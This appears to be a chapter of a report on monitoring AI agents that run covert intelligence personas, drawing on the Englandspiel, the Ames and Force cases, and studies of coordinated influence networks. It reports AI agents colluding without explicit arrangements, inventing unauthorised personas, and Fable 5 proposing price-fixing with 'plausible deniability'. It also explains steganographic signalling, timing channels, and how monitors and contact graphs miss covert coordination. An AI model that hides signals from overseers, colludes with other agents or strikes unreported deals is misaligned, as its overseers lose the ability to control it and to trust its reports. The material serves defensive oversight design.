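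If "Hello" always meant "they suspect you", a monitor that knew this could flag the word, but half of Nora's ordinary messages would trigger it too. If the signal were used only once, the monitor would also have no long record in which to count occurrences. The square-root law limits steady leakage but does not protect against one well-timed warning, which could do far more damage than a year of leaked freight data.

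The two parties need to have agreed on the code. *A Square Root Law for Active Wardens* reports that a warden who alters messages can delay their first secret exchange indefinitely, with a vanishingly small rate of error, but only if they shared no key beforehand. That is somewhat reassuring if Nora's agent tries to signal to a stranger, but less so if the recipient is another copy of the same model. Two copies start out with nearly everything in common, so they might settle on the same convention without exchanging one. This is speculation, but overseers who run many personas on one model have reason to test it.

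### Englandspiel

From 1942 to 1944, German counter-intelligence officers in the occupied Netherlands ran a deception called Englandspiel, or "England game". They captured agents of the Special Operations Executive (SOE), the British organisation that carried out sabotage and supported resistance groups, and used the agents' radios and codes to send messages to London. SOE kept sending agents, weapons and supplies, which the Germans seized. They captured more than 50 agents and executed most of them.

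One of the radio operators was H. M. G. Lauwers. The foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, later told Parliament that SOE had parachuted Lauwers into the Netherlands in late 1941 (Hansard, *British Secret Service (Mr. H. M. G. Lauwers)*). According to *Operation North Pole*, Time's review of the German officer Hermann Giskes's memoir, Lauwers sat down at his radio in a German police headquarters near The Hague at 2 p.m. on 15 March 1942. The Germans were ready to jam the signal at the first misplaced dot or dash, and he sent their text exactly as they wanted it.

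Lauwers said that his British instructions told him to garble every 16th letter. By leaving out these agreed errors, he was telling London that the Germans had caught him. His captors were looking for something added to the message, so they missed the omission. They might have noticed it if they could have compared the text with his earlier messages, which would have had errors at regular intervals.

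Headquarters in London should have noticed, but it carried on. Similar failures happened outside the Dutch operation. CIA's *Review SOE in France* describes another captured SOE operator who deliberately left out his check. Headquarters replied, "Why have you forgotten security check? Hereafter please include." Since the Germans controlled his radio, the reply would also have alerted them to the missing check.

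MI6, the other British service involved, did better. Willem van der Reyden, an MI6 agent whom the Germans arrested in February 1942, also left out his check when they made him transmit, and TracesOfWar's *England game* reports that MI6 then broke off contact. According to notes in a CIA file, the German officer Giskes claimed he had only heard of the arrest, but his colleague Joseph Schreieder said Giskes interviewed the prisoner and was there when London failed to answer. Schreieder's account agrees with the report that MI6 stopped replying.

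Nobody has fully explained why SOE ignored the warnings. An official Dutch inquiry left the question unresolved, with some suspicion of treachery at SOE's headquarters, according to The Spectator (1953). Van der Mandele, an economist who has written about the affair, suggests that psychologists would call it tunnel vision, a reluctance to consider alternatives to a preferred explanation. He adds that the Dutch section wasn't the only one to miss signs that the Germans controlled a radio. A traitor in the Dutch section is therefore less needed to explain the failure, though still possible.

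Headquarters may also have grown used to free operators forgetting their checks. Suppose the enemy has captured 2% of operators, captured operators always omit the check, and free operators forget it in 10% of messages. After one missing check, the chance that the operator has been captured is only about 17%. After three in a row, it is about 95%, if each lapse is independent. The evidence would be weaker if the operator were habitually careless, but it would still justify asking him a question that only a free man would answer correctly, and delaying the next parachute drop until he did.

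For a persona's overseers, the case is a warning about their own alarms as well as the agent's signals. London had a working check and the right result, but had apparently not decided what to do if the check was missing. A hidden signal can also get through and change nothing because the recipient fails to act on it. Overseers therefore can't conclude that a persona has sent no signals just because nobody has responded to one.

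### Rewriting messages before they go out

A service can have a second model reword every message before it is sent, while keeping the meaning. This would destroy a code based on greetings, sentence length or the order of the ports. For stopping a one-bit signal, rewording is more useful than a detector because it also works against codes that nobody has discovered. Given the result on active wardens, it should begin with the persona's first message, before the agent and an outsider can agree on anything.

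Wang and Moulin's active warden has to keep the altered text reasonably close to what the sender wrote, and the same limit applies here. If the agent signals by saying whether Nora's daughter feels better this week, a faithful rewrite will preserve the signal. Changing the facts would stop it, but Nora would soon contradict herself.

Rewriting can also damage a relationship. A manager who has corresponded with Nora for six months knows how she writes, and may notice if her condolences suddenly sound impersonal. Using the same rewriter from the start could avoid a sudden change, though it would tend to remove the small oddities that make her seem real. Rewriting may also introduce errors. "We can't help with the visa" might become "we'll see what we can do about the visa", so the monitor has to check the final version against the authorisation record. The log should keep both versions so the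 overseers can tell which model made the promise.

The rewriter itself could add a signal if it runs on the same model as the agent and has the same aims. A different model with no memory of earlier conversations would be safer.

Rewording a message occasionally exposes a code. A wartime censor changed the telegram "father is dead" to "father is deceased", and the recipient wrote back to ask whether father was dead or deceased, a difference an ordinary relative would hardly have cared about. A puzzled reply to a reworded message from Nora is weaker evidence, because the manager may only have noticed that she sounds odd.

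### Timing and formatting

An agent can also signal through when it sends a message. If it can choose any hour of the day, the timing of each message can carry up to 4.6 bits. Wang and Moulin mention a network that scrambles the timing of its data packets to stop a similar leak. For a persona, the gateway could delay each message by a random amount of up to three hours. The agent could then reliably signal only about eight different periods in a day, or three bits per message.

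The gateway could go further and choose the sending time itself, within the hours when Nora is supposed to be awake. That would remove nearly all of the signal, though the agent could still send one by choosing whether to write on a given day. The gateway should vary the times as a person would, because always answering at exactly 9 a.m. would block the signal but make a consultant like Nora look automated.

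Software can standardize greetings, spacing and punctuation, and sort every list alphabetically. Few managers would notice, and sorting would remove the signal hidden in the order of Nora's freight rates without inconveniencing the reader. Delaying messages does more harm, so an officer should be able to send an urgent reply at once, and the log should record who made that decision.

### Comparing a persona with its own history

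A monitor can look for changes in a persona's habits over thousands of messages, as in the example with questions. The square-root law is a reason to prefer this method, but the monitor must keep complete records for years.

The overseers won't know which habit to count. If they test 1,000 habits and investigate every excess of two standard deviations, about 23 will look suspicious by chance. Raising the threshold to four standard deviations would nearly eliminate these false alarms, but the steady agent in the example needed 25,600 messages to reach it. Pooling the traffic of many personas would be quicker if they all used the same code, but if only one did, the others would dilute the evidence. As of 2010, Ker knew of no good strategy for combining evidence from many covers, and called this a very practical problem.

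If an agent has signalled from its first day, overseers also have no clean history to compare its messages against. They could instead give fresh copies of the model the same conversations and compare their replies with the agent's. Copies without the agent's notes would be unlikely to reproduce a code that the agent had agreed on with an outsider, though they might reproduce one that comes naturally to the model.

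An agent's notes may be easier to examine than its messages. Ker reports that, for the square-root law to hold, the two parties' shared secret key has to grow at least in proportion to the payload. An agent that hides a lot of information over many months may therefore have to store a large key, and its overseers can search its memory. Filler mentions Russian spies who hid information in pictures they posted online until the FBI exposed them in 2010. According to the news reports he cites, the method failed because their keys were discovered. A one-bit code needs almost no key, so a memory search would be much less likely to find it.

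### Watching what outsiders do

Overseers can ignore the code and watch whether outsiders act on information that nobody openly gave them. Suppose Nora never mentioned when the tanker *Maribel* would dock, but one of the managers moves his best people to Gdynia for exactly that day. He seems to know the date, even though every word she wrote to him may look innocent.

He could have heard it from the port, a broker or the crew. If he had a one in 20 chance of picking the right day anyway, one match is weak evidence, but three independent matches would happen by luck only once in 8,000 attempts. A service that watches 300 contacts, each making one such decision, should still expect about 15 matches by luck. The overseers therefore need to write down beforehand which facts and contacts they are watching, so that they don't pick out lucky matches afterward and treat them as evidence.

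Checking the agent's access log makes the comparison more informative. If managers act on dates that their persona's agent has read, but not on similar dates that it hasn't, the agent becomes a more likely source than gossip at the port. A service could set up this comparison by randomly choosing which harmless facts each agent sees.

This method has serious drawbacks. By the time the manager moves his staff, the secret has already leaked, and if the date could have come only from the customs official, the official is already in danger. Watching the manager closely enough may require another source inside his company, or surveillance that intrudes on someone who has done nothing wrong. A clever recipient may also wait, or use the information in a way that nobody sees. But the method can still work when the hidden signal leaves no statistical trace, unlike a monitor that reads only the messages.

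## Finding coordination in contact patterns

The agents behind two of the service's personas, Nora Weiss and a Hamburg shipbroker named Tomas Lind, might work together without writing a suspicious sentence. They could still reveal this by answering the same posts within minutes of each other, reading the same obscure page or writing to the same manager. A monitor can look for such patterns in metadata (the record of which account contacted which, when and by what route) without reading the messages. But the service may have told the two personas to support each other, in which case the same patterns only show that the agents are following instructions.

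### Building a contact graph

A contact graph is a set of points joined by links. Here the points are personas, outsiders, and the pages and files that agents use. Software can build it from logs in four steps:

1. The gateway that sends the agents' messages records the sending account, the receiving account, the channel and the time. Each message becomes a link from one account to another.
2. The gateway and the file store also record which pages and files each agent opens or changes. Writing makes a link from the agent to the page, and reading makes one from the page to the agent.
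3. The software groups accounts that the same agent runs, so that one agent with two accounts doesn't look like two.
4. It then traces the routes by which information could have travelled. If Tomas's agent edits a page at ten o'clock and Nora's opens it at eleven, something may have passed between them. If Nora's agent opened it only at nine, nothing could have reached her that way.

A route can also run through a person, for example when Nora tells a manager something and he repeats it to Tomas. Her message log would contain only what she told the manager.

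An agent's reading is harder to record than its writing. One visit to a networking site may show the agent a hundred posts it didn't request, any of which could come from another persona. A log that contains only the site's address would miss all of these connections between personas, so the gateway has to keep a list of what the site displayed.

### What the mission approved

The monitor needs to compare this graph with a second one that shows the approved links between personas. Nora's authorisation record lists only the outsiders she may contact. Tomas belongs to the same service, so the officer who plans the operation has to approve these links separately. Each approval should cover a particular kind of contact. Tomas might be allowed to comment on Nora's public posts twice a week, but not to introduce her to his contacts or exchange files with her.

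A link between two agents that appears in the logs but was not approved is a reason to investigate. An approved link can also become a problem if the agents use it far more than expected or for another purpose. An officer should be especially careful about allowing one persona to vouch for another, because outsiders will take the endorsement as an independent person's opinion. The AISI agent that invented two programmers used the same tactic without permission.

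### Timing, links, wording and infrastructure

Investigators outside an operation usually have no approvals to consult, so they look for accounts that behave too much alike. In July and August 2022, for example, Twitter and Meta removed Pentagon-linked accounts that promoted American interests in the Middle East and Central Asia. The companies gave part of the data to Graphika, a firm that analyses social networks, and the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group. *Unheard Voice* (2022), their joint report, examined 146 Twitter accounts, some of them openly American, along with 39 Facebook profiles, 16 pages, two groups and 26 Instagram accounts.

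Posting times were some of the clearest evidence of coordination. Accounts in three of the four regional groups posted almost exclusively in the first second of a minute, where only about one in 60 posts would fall if they were made at random moments. Two groups typically posted at 15- or 30-minute intervals. Meta's *Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* (2022) also reports that the network posted mainly during American business hours, although its personas claimed to live in the countries they wrote about.

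Shared pictures and wording also suggested that the accounts were coordinated. Several invented news outlets used the same pictures, and Meta found that each added its own logo. Some waited hours or days before repeating a post, or changed the caption slightly, which Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory took as an attempt to hide the connection. One page published a word-for-word Russian translation of a news bulletin from the US embassy in Tajikistan, and other accounts then shared the same excerpt from an article that it linked to. Accounts also took content from websites connected to the US military.

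The researchers couldn't examine most of the infrastructure, such as servers, log-ins and payment accounts, because neither platform shared the technical details of its investigation. Infrastructure evidence was more useful in 2026, when DiResta traced the seven news sites that a Pentagon contractor was advertising. Four of them contained the same Google tag container, a piece of code for managing a site's tracking tools, as an older site that named US Central Command as its sponsor. Six bylines also appeared on more than one of the supposedly separate sites.

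These signs are much weaker evidence of coordination between agents when a service is monitoring its own. Nora and Tomas may post on the minute because the service uses one scheduling program, and at the same hours because the same shift of officers reviews them. They may share links because they have the same briefing, and sound alike because they have the same approved themes and run on the same language model. If they use the same internet relay, somebody has been careless with their cover, but the agents needn't have arranged it.

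The 2022 findings also give no false-alarm rate, because Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory began with accounts that the platforms had already removed. Their work shows what a coordinated network can look like, but not how often unrelated accounts look the same. Platforms have additional evidence that outsiders can't check. TimesLIVE's *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024) reports that Reuters found at least 300 accounts matching former officials' descriptions of an American military operation in the Philippines. Almost all were created in the summer of 2020 and centred on one slogan. X (formerly Twitter) removed them based on activity patterns and internal data.

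### The Pentagon's review

After the takedowns, the Pentagon ordered a review that required commands running psychological operations to provide a detailed account of their activities by the following month, according to The Washington Times (2022), which was relaying a Washington Post report. Pentagon spokesman Pat Ryder confirmed the review but would not say whether the military had run the accounts. He cautioned against assuming that it had, which left open the possibility that another government agency was responsible, according to Malay Mail (2022).

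Ryder may have known more than he could say. But the order to the commands suggests that the Pentagon's leaders lacked a complete, current picture of their own personas. Without one, they couldn't compare a network outsiders had found with the one they had approved. Meta reported in November that its investigation had found links to people associated with the US military.

Without technical data, *Unheard Voice* similarly could not determine how the covert accounts were related to the openly American ones. It found a few connections, including some shared content and an account that posed as an Iraqi but had earlier claimed to work for the US military.

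### Coordination without a conversation

The people behind the 2022 network probably coordinated it through ordinary instructions and scheduling software. Agents may be able to coordinate with less. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) simulated a social network with 50 agents, all running on the model Llama 3.3 70B. Ten were operators who had to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, half of them sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed. The Web Conference 2026 accepted the paper, according to the University of Southern California, where several of the researchers work (Ballon, 2026, *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns*).

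The experiment had three conditions, with three 50-round runs of each. In the first, the operators knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew the names of the other operators. In the third, they also met privately every five rounds to review their results and propose tactics, and a separate agent turned the proposals into a ranked list of five strategies for everyone.

| Measure | Goal only | Teammates' names | Joint planning |
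|---|---|---|---|
| Share of operators' re-shares that went to other operators | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Share of operators' comments that went to other operators | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Density of links among operators | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Similarity of operators' posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Overlap in what pairs of operators re-shared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Share of all original posts with the hashtag | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.54 |

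Density is the share of possible links that exist. Ten operators can have 90 one-way links, so a density of 0.89 means about 80 existed. For comparison, the similarity of ordinary users' posts was between 0.61 and 0.63, and the overlap in what they re-shared was 0.11.

Orlando and colleagues conclude that knowing one's teammates produced nearly as much coordination as planning together. This holds for links among the operators, where knowing names alone produced all or most of the increase. But names produced less than half of the increase in both overlapping re-shares and posts with the hashtag, so planning still helped the operators choose the same content and spread their message.

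The increase may come partly from being told to cooperate rather than from the names. The main text states that no operator received explicit guidelines for coordinating, but the appendix describes the prompt with the names as adding explicit instructions for coordination. The researchers acknowledge that with only ten operators, density was already close to its maximum, which could hide a larger benefit from planning. They repeated each condition only three times and used a single model. Ballon reports that they later ran the simulation with 500 agents and got consistent results.

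In the goal-only condition, operators did not know who their teammates were, yet 82% of their re-shares were of teammates' posts. If every account had posted equally often and the operators had chosen at random, the figure would have been about 18%. They probably found one another's posts useful because the posts promoted the same candidate. Agents with the same task can therefore look like a team to a persona's overseers even if none of them knows that the others exist.

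### What a search for messages would miss

In the condition with names but no planning, the operators had no private channel and did not discuss strategy. They read one another's public posts and copied what had worked. A monitor that looks only for explicit arrangements, such as "I'll vouch for you if you vouch for me", would have found none. One operator explained that it wanted to re-share a post because "it has already gained engagement from several teammates". A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning might notice a remark like this, but the re-share itself would look ordinary.

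The overseers should therefore record which other accounts each agent knows to be part of the service. If Nora's agent learns that Tomas's account also belongs to the service, it may begin supporting him without asking anyone. Both agents could truthfully report that they had never agreed to anything. But outsiders would see two apparently independent people backing each other, so the authorisation record needs a rule about public support as well as private messages.

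An experiment could help distinguish this kind of response from a shared briefing. Each week, the gateway could hide Tomas's posts from a random half of the other personas. A news story or a new instruction would affect both halves alike. If only the agents that can see his posts begin to repeat his arguments, they are responding to him. The test would take many weeks if there are few personas, and it would temporarily disrupt support that the mission had approved.

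### Forty personas and 780 pairs

Suppose a service runs 40 personas, which form 780 possible pairs (40 × 39 / 2). The service has approved 60 of these pairs to coordinate, leaving 720 that should have no special connection. Every week, a monitor tests whether each pair's activity is more alike than chance would explain, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It will raise about seven false alarms a week, or roughly 370 a year.

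If one of the 720 pairs is coordinating, and the test has a 90% chance of catching it, only about one alarm in nine will be correct. Requiring a pair to fail the test two weeks in a row would reduce false alarms to about four a year, and would still have an 81% chance of catching the coordinating pair in any given two weeks. But this assumes that each week's errors are independent, which they aren't if an innocent coincidence recurs every week, such as Nora and Tomas both reading the shipping news at nine every morning.

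The monitor can account for routine by repeatedly comparing Nora's activity on one day with Tomas's on a different day. Any similarity between these mismatched days comes from their daily habits. If their activity matches much more closely on the same days, habits alone don't explain it, though both could still be responding to the same news story.

The approved pairs need a separate test. The ordinary test would flag most of them every week because they are supposed to act together, but exempting them would let them hide anything else they arranged. The monitor should check whether the kind and amount of their contact match what was approved.

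The number of pairs also grows much faster than the number of personas. Four hundred personas make 79,800 pairs, so if the service had approved only a small share of the pairs, a 1% false-alarm rate would flag nearly 800 innocent pairs a week. Testing larger groups makes the problem worse, since even 40 personas can form 9,880 groups of three.

### A page that many agents read

Suppose that one agent adds a note to a public page about port closures, and 12 others read it over the next two weeks. The agents' notes on GitHub and the message board at OpenAI worked in much this way. The 12 readers make 66 pairs, but no two of them have exchanged a message. Each agent opened hundreds of pages, and each pair has only this one in common, so a test that examines pairs one at a time will probably flag none of them.

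A common refinement makes the problem worse. To measure how far two operators re-shared the same posts, Orlando and colleagues used TF-IDF, a weighting that reduces the importance of items many accounts have in common. In its simplest form, the weight of an item is

ln(number of agents / number of agents that used it)

With 40 agents, a page that two of them read has a weight of 3.0, one that 12 read has a weight of 1.2, and one that all 40 read has a weight of zero. This makes sense for spotting a small ring among many unrelated users, because many people share a popular post without coordinating. But a message board would count for less with each agent that joined it. Some versions of the formula keep the weight above zero but still lower it as the number of readers grows.

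The monitor can avoid this by counting readers for each page instead of comparing pairs. If each of the 40 agents independently has a 1% chance of opening a particular obscure page in a week, five or more will open it in about one week out of 20,000. With a threshold of five readers, a monitor that watches 10,000 such pages would still raise a false alarm about every two weeks, but 12 readers would be almost impossible by chance.

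Some pages are more obscure than others, and every agent on a shipping mission may need the same port timetable. So the monitor should give priority to pages that the agents can also write on, and look for cases where one agent wrote something before the others read it. Somebody then has to read what the agent wrote, because the pattern is harmless if, for example, the agent was correcting a port's opening hours.

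### What platforms and model providers can see

A service can log everything its own agents do, but it sees little of what the accounts they talk to are doing. Other companies can see different parts of the activity. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT users linked to Rybar, a Russian network with about 1.4 million subscribers to its main Telegram channel. One user generated seven tweets from a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account with no declared connection to Rybar.

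A reader on X would have seen what looked like six people making separate remarks. OpenAI could see that the remarks came from one prompt, but it could not confirm how they reached the accounts, some of which also posted material from elsewhere. X presumably had information about who logged in to the accounts, but did not have the prompt. Combining such evidence can help, and OpenAI began another investigation described in the same report after a lead from Meta.

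Providers can also see how a network is managed. In OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), one user made logos for a dozen Telegram channels with different names, aimed at five countries, and repeatedly asked for summaries in Russian of what the channels were doing. In OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026), users asked ChatGPT to edit their work reports, one of which described a plan for accounts to amplify one another while looking organic, and for staff to keep the accounts' activity separate so that Facebook would not detect the connection. Both cases involve people using a chatbot, so they are evidence of what a provider can see, not of how agents coordinate.

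The most valuable evidence for Nora's overseers might be about her contacts. If all three managers' accounts log in from one device, a hostile service may be running them. The networking site could detect this, but the service running Nora could not, because its logs contain only Nora's side and what the managers send her.

Asking the site would reveal that Nora is a persona, and the site would probably remove her. Meta, for example, applies its rules against coordinated fake accounts regardless of who is behind them. A takedown can still be informative. If the site suspends Nora, Tomas and a third account that the service does not recognise, the overseers should find out what connected the third account to the other two.

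### When two services' personas meet

The unfamiliar account might belong to an ally. Suppose a friendly service runs Viktor Hale, a persona posing as a marine insurer. He and Nora meet on a trade forum. Each agent reports a promising new contact with access to shipping data, and both services approve further conversation.

The two agents now spend weeks winning each other's trust. Nora buys a market report from Viktor for €400 and sells him another in return. If the two services later exchange intelligence, each may treat the other's report as independent confirmation of its own, even though both came from the same two invented personas. Nora's monitor may also notice that Viktor asks too many questions about cargoes and conclude that a hostile service sent him. Both agents have stayed within their approvals, and neither service has enough information to recognise the mistake.

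The services could list their personas' accounts in a shared register, so that an officer considering a new contact could check whether another service had already listed the account. This would prevent wasted effort, false confirmation and some unnecessary counter-intelligence investigations. It would also help a government quickly establish whether one of its own agencies was behind a network that outsiders had exposed.

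But a complete register would be one of the most valuable documents a hostile service could steal. It would unmask every persona at once and endanger the real people who had confided in them, which is the kind of damage that keeping each operation in its own compartment is meant to prevent. The questions are sensitive too. When Nora's service asks about Viktor, it reveals its interest in him, and a positive answer reveals an ally's operation.

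Scrambling the account names with a standard one-way function, or hash, would give little protection, because a thief could hash every public account on a networking site and look for matches. The services could instead use private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two parties find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest. Each could submit its personas and its new contacts, and learn only that Viktor appeared in both submissions. The services would also have to limit the number of checks, or a dishonest participant could submit millions of accounts as supposed contacts and discover the personas among them.

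The result should go to one cleared officer in each service, not to the agents. Telling Nora's agent that Viktor is on the same side would give it the kind of knowledge that may have led the simulated operators to support one another. The officers could have both agents let the correspondence lapse, and could mark any reports that came from it. A negative result would mean only that no participating service had listed the account. Viktor could still work for a hostile service, an ally outside the arrangement, or a contractor whose personas nobody had entered.

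## Side deals struck under cover of approved contact

If the agent behind Nora Weiss trades a promise of visa help for a shipping manager's cargo list, the contact graph won't change, because Nora already has permission to write to him and does so every week. Approved relationships make bargains easy to hide, as two American officers showed years before AI agents could hold such conversations.

A side deal involves an offer and an exchange that differ from what the overseers approved or were told. The offer may be a promise, a request or only a hint. The exchange may be incomplete. For example, a manager might send a list today and expect a visa next year. An officer can correct an unapproved promise within a day or so if the agent reports it truthfully, but an unreported promise can go uncorrected for years.

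### Aldrich Ames

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in April 1985, and the FBI did not arrest him until February 1994. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994) draws heavily on an investigation by the CIA's inspector general, whose staff interviewed over 300 people.

Ames ran the branch that checked whether the CIA's Soviet operations were secure, which let him learn about the agency's sources around the world. From March 1984 he also met Soviet embassy officials in Washington to judge whether the CIA might recruit them. He used a false name and claimed to be a Soviet expert on the Intelligence Community Staff, a persona similar to Nora's. A CIA field office, his immediate supervisor and the FBI had approved the meetings, and he had to report every meeting.

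In April 1985 Ames arranged to see Sergey Chuvakhin, an arms-control specialist at the Soviet embassy. The CIA thought Ames was assessing a possible source, but he left an envelope for the embassy's senior KGB officer, asking for $50,000. In return he described two or three Soviets who had offered to work for the CIA. Ames believed the KGB already controlled them, so he thought he was giving away almost nothing. The KGB paid him through Chuvakhin on 17 May.

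Ames later said that he had planned to do this only once. But on 13 June, without any request or promise of more money, he gave Chuvakhin documents that identified more than ten of the CIA's and FBI's most important sources. The FBI eventually identified more than 14 lunch meetings between May 1985 and July 1986, at which Ames regularly collected between $20,000 and $50,000 in cash.

Ames filed reports at first. A CIA official told the committee that Ames had to make the contact look good enough to continue, but not so good that a colleague would want to take it over. By July 1985 he had stopped submitting written reports, although he still mentioned some meetings to the field office. The FBI knew that the meetings were continuing and asked the CIA two or three times for the reports. None came, and neither agency pursued the matter. The FBI assumed that Ames was slow with his paperwork, which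 was reasonable because he had been late with reports and expense accounts for years, but the assumption helped hide his crime.

The same thing happened in Rome, where Ames worked from 1986 to 1989. His colleagues knew he was meeting a Soviet embassy official and assumed he was trying to recruit the man. A subordinate searched the office database and concluded that Ames was not reporting all of the meetings, but told no senior manager. Colleagues also noticed his spending, including phone bills of $5,000 a month. Ames let them believe his wife came from a rich Colombian family. The CIA had vetted her before the marriage but had made no financial checks in Colombia.

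Money eventually led investigators to Ames. He earned less than $70,000 a year and had bought a $540,000 house with cash. An internal CIA memo described his unexplained wealth in December 1990, and in 1991 the CIA renewed its stalled search for a traitor. In 1992 investigators compared his bank deposits with the dates of his known meetings with Chuvakhin and found that deposits tended to follow the meetings.

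### Carl Force

Carl Force worked for the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) on a Baltimore task force investigating Silk Road, an underground online market. His target was the man who ran it as Dread Pirate Roberts, whom a jury later found to be Ross Ulbricht. Force was authorized to approach him only as "Nob", according to Courthouse News's report on the criminal complaint. The Department of Justice's *Former Federal Agents Charged With Bitcoin Money Laundering and Wire Fraud* (2015) announced the charges against Force and another member of the task force. Force later pleaded guilty.

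As Nob, Force accepted bitcoin from Ulbricht worth roughly $100,000 or more. The payments were evidence of a crime and so belonged to the government, but according to the Department of Justice's *Former DEA Agent Sentenced*, Force admitted that he falsified his official reports and kept them. He also invented a second persona, "French Maid", without telling his colleagues, and used it to sell Ulbricht information about the government's investigation for about another $100,000.

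Nob's correspondence contained a warning sign. Ulbricht once sent Nob an unencrypted message about a payment, and Force, writing as Nob, told him to always use encryption. Gambaryan, an investigator, said this instruction had no legitimate purpose in the case, according to KTVU's *'Silk Road' investigators charged with fraud, money laundering*. The advice would have suited Nob's cover, since a real drug dealer might have given it. It looks suspicious only to someone who knows that the investigation needed a readable record of the payments.

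Force's finances also showed warning signs. The complaint alleged that they "spiked" soon after he joined the investigation in February 2012, and that he deposited $776,000 from bitcoin sales. It also alleged that he worked for a digital currency exchange while still at the DEA, had it freeze a customer's account without legal grounds, and took the customer's money, according to emptywheel's *The Crooks Who Took Down Silk Road* (2015).

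Investigators learned about the sale by French Maid from documents that the buyer, Ulbricht, had kept on his computer. Force's own reports would not have revealed it. He had denied to prosecutors that he ever used the name French Maid, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Silk Road Task Force Agent Pleads Guilty*.

### Checks that might have caught them sooner

Both men controlled the official account of their own contacts, so the most useful checks rely on evidence that the officer or agent did not write.

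Overseers can begin by comparing contact reports with independent records. In the Ames case, the FBI knew about meetings for which it had no reports, but nobody was responsible for following up on the missing reports. For Nora, software can match every conversation in the gateway's log with the agent's reports. It should alert a named person as soon as a report is overdue, even if the agent is often late, and that person should have to resolve the alert. They should not work for the officer who runs the persona, because in Rome a colleague found the discrepancy and kept it to herself.

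The comparison should cover what the reports contain as well as whether they exist. To do this, the overseers need a promise ledger that lists everything an outsider could now expect from the persona. Each entry would give the exact words, the date, anything the outsider has to do in return, the approval that covers the promise, and whether it has been kept. The monitor should build the ledger from the messages, without relying on the agent's reports. The ledger should also list requests the agent has not answered, because a manager who asks for a visa and gets no clear refusal may assume the answer is yes.

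A ledger can also show when small promises add up. If Nora and Tomas Lind each pay the same manager the €1,200 their records allow, both agents have kept to their limits, but the service may have paid twice what it intended. The totals should therefore cover every persona that deals with the same outsider.

Ames's deposits show why totals matter. At his US banks, he usually kept each cash deposit under $10,000 to avoid reporting rules, so a $50,000 payment would have taken at least six deposits. Each was small enough to look ordinary, though he also put much larger sums into Swiss accounts, including one deposit of over $300,000. By 1 May 1989, the KGB had paid him over $1.8 million, or about $450,000 a year, more than six times his salary.

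An AI agent has no salary and normally no bank account, so tracing benefits works differently than it does for a person. Overseers should track what the service gives to outsiders, including money, introductions and help with officials, and what outsiders give to the agent, such as a password, an account or the use of a computer. An agent could accept a benefit as a means to something else, just as Mythos 5 looked for ways to pay for a phone number during its 2026 incident.

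Another check is to find out what the outsider thinks he has agreed to. In the Force case, investigators learned this from Ulbricht's computer, but a service can't usually seize a source's files. An officer could ask the manager, perhaps in Nora's name, what he expects to happen next. An open question is better than asking whether anyone has promised him a visa, which might give him the idea. The overseers can also watch what he does. If he resigns from his job or starts taking unusual risks, he may believe that somebody will look after him. He may also have found a better job, so this is a reason to reread the conversation, not proof of a deal.

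Finally, a second officer can take over the relationship. If the CIA official was right, Ames made Chuvakhin look unpromising because he feared such a handover. A new officer expecting a possible recruit might have met someone waiting for classified documents.

Handing over a text conversation is easier, because the manager doesn't have to know that anything has changed. A human or a different model could write as Nora for a week and see whether the manager refers to an understanding that is missing from the ledger. At first, the successor should read the messages but not the agent's private notes, since the agent might have recorded an improper promise there as settled policy.

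Handing a persona to another officer does not necessarily stop a side deal. The conversation between Ulbricht and French Maid could have continued even if another officer had taken over Nob. A replacement from the same unit may also face the same temptations or, in Nora's case, the same pressure to produce a recruit. Bridges, the other member of Force's task force whom prosecutors charged, had allegedly diverted more than $800,000 in bitcoin.

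### Price-fixing among AI agents

Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run small businesses, has published some of the most direct evidence of agents making deals that nobody asked for. In its Vending-Bench Arena, several agents each run a simulated vending machine at the same location for a year and can email their competitors. According to the instructions in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, each agent's goal is to make more profit than the others, and only the most profitable may continue operating afterwards. The instructions permit contact with competitors but do not mention agreements on price.

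Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five runs in which Fable 5 competed against Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, and GPT-5.5 never did. In separate business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten, so there is stronger evidence that both models will collude than that one does so more than the other.

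Part of the difference may be that Fable 5 talked to its competitors more. It sent about six times as many e-mails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did. But after Andon Labs adjusted for the total number of e-mails, Fable 5's rate of e-mails about coordination was still more than twice that of Opus 4.8.

Fable 5's reasoning would have been useful to a monitor. In one run, Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in that run, it considered an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization" and would leave it with "plausible deniability". Anthropic has since cited this as a milder example of the biased reasoning it found in the Mythos 5 incident. An agent that describes a promise of protection as "building rapport" would be reasoning in much the same way.

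Fable 5 also planned to make a competitor dependent on it by selling the competitor stock, so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. But it refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend less on how harmful an action is than on how easy it is to detect. If so, vague promises would be especially hard for overseers to deal with, since they are harder to flag than payments. Andon Labs warns against reading too much into one evaluation, though. The model may also have learned a firmer rule against fraud than against collusion.

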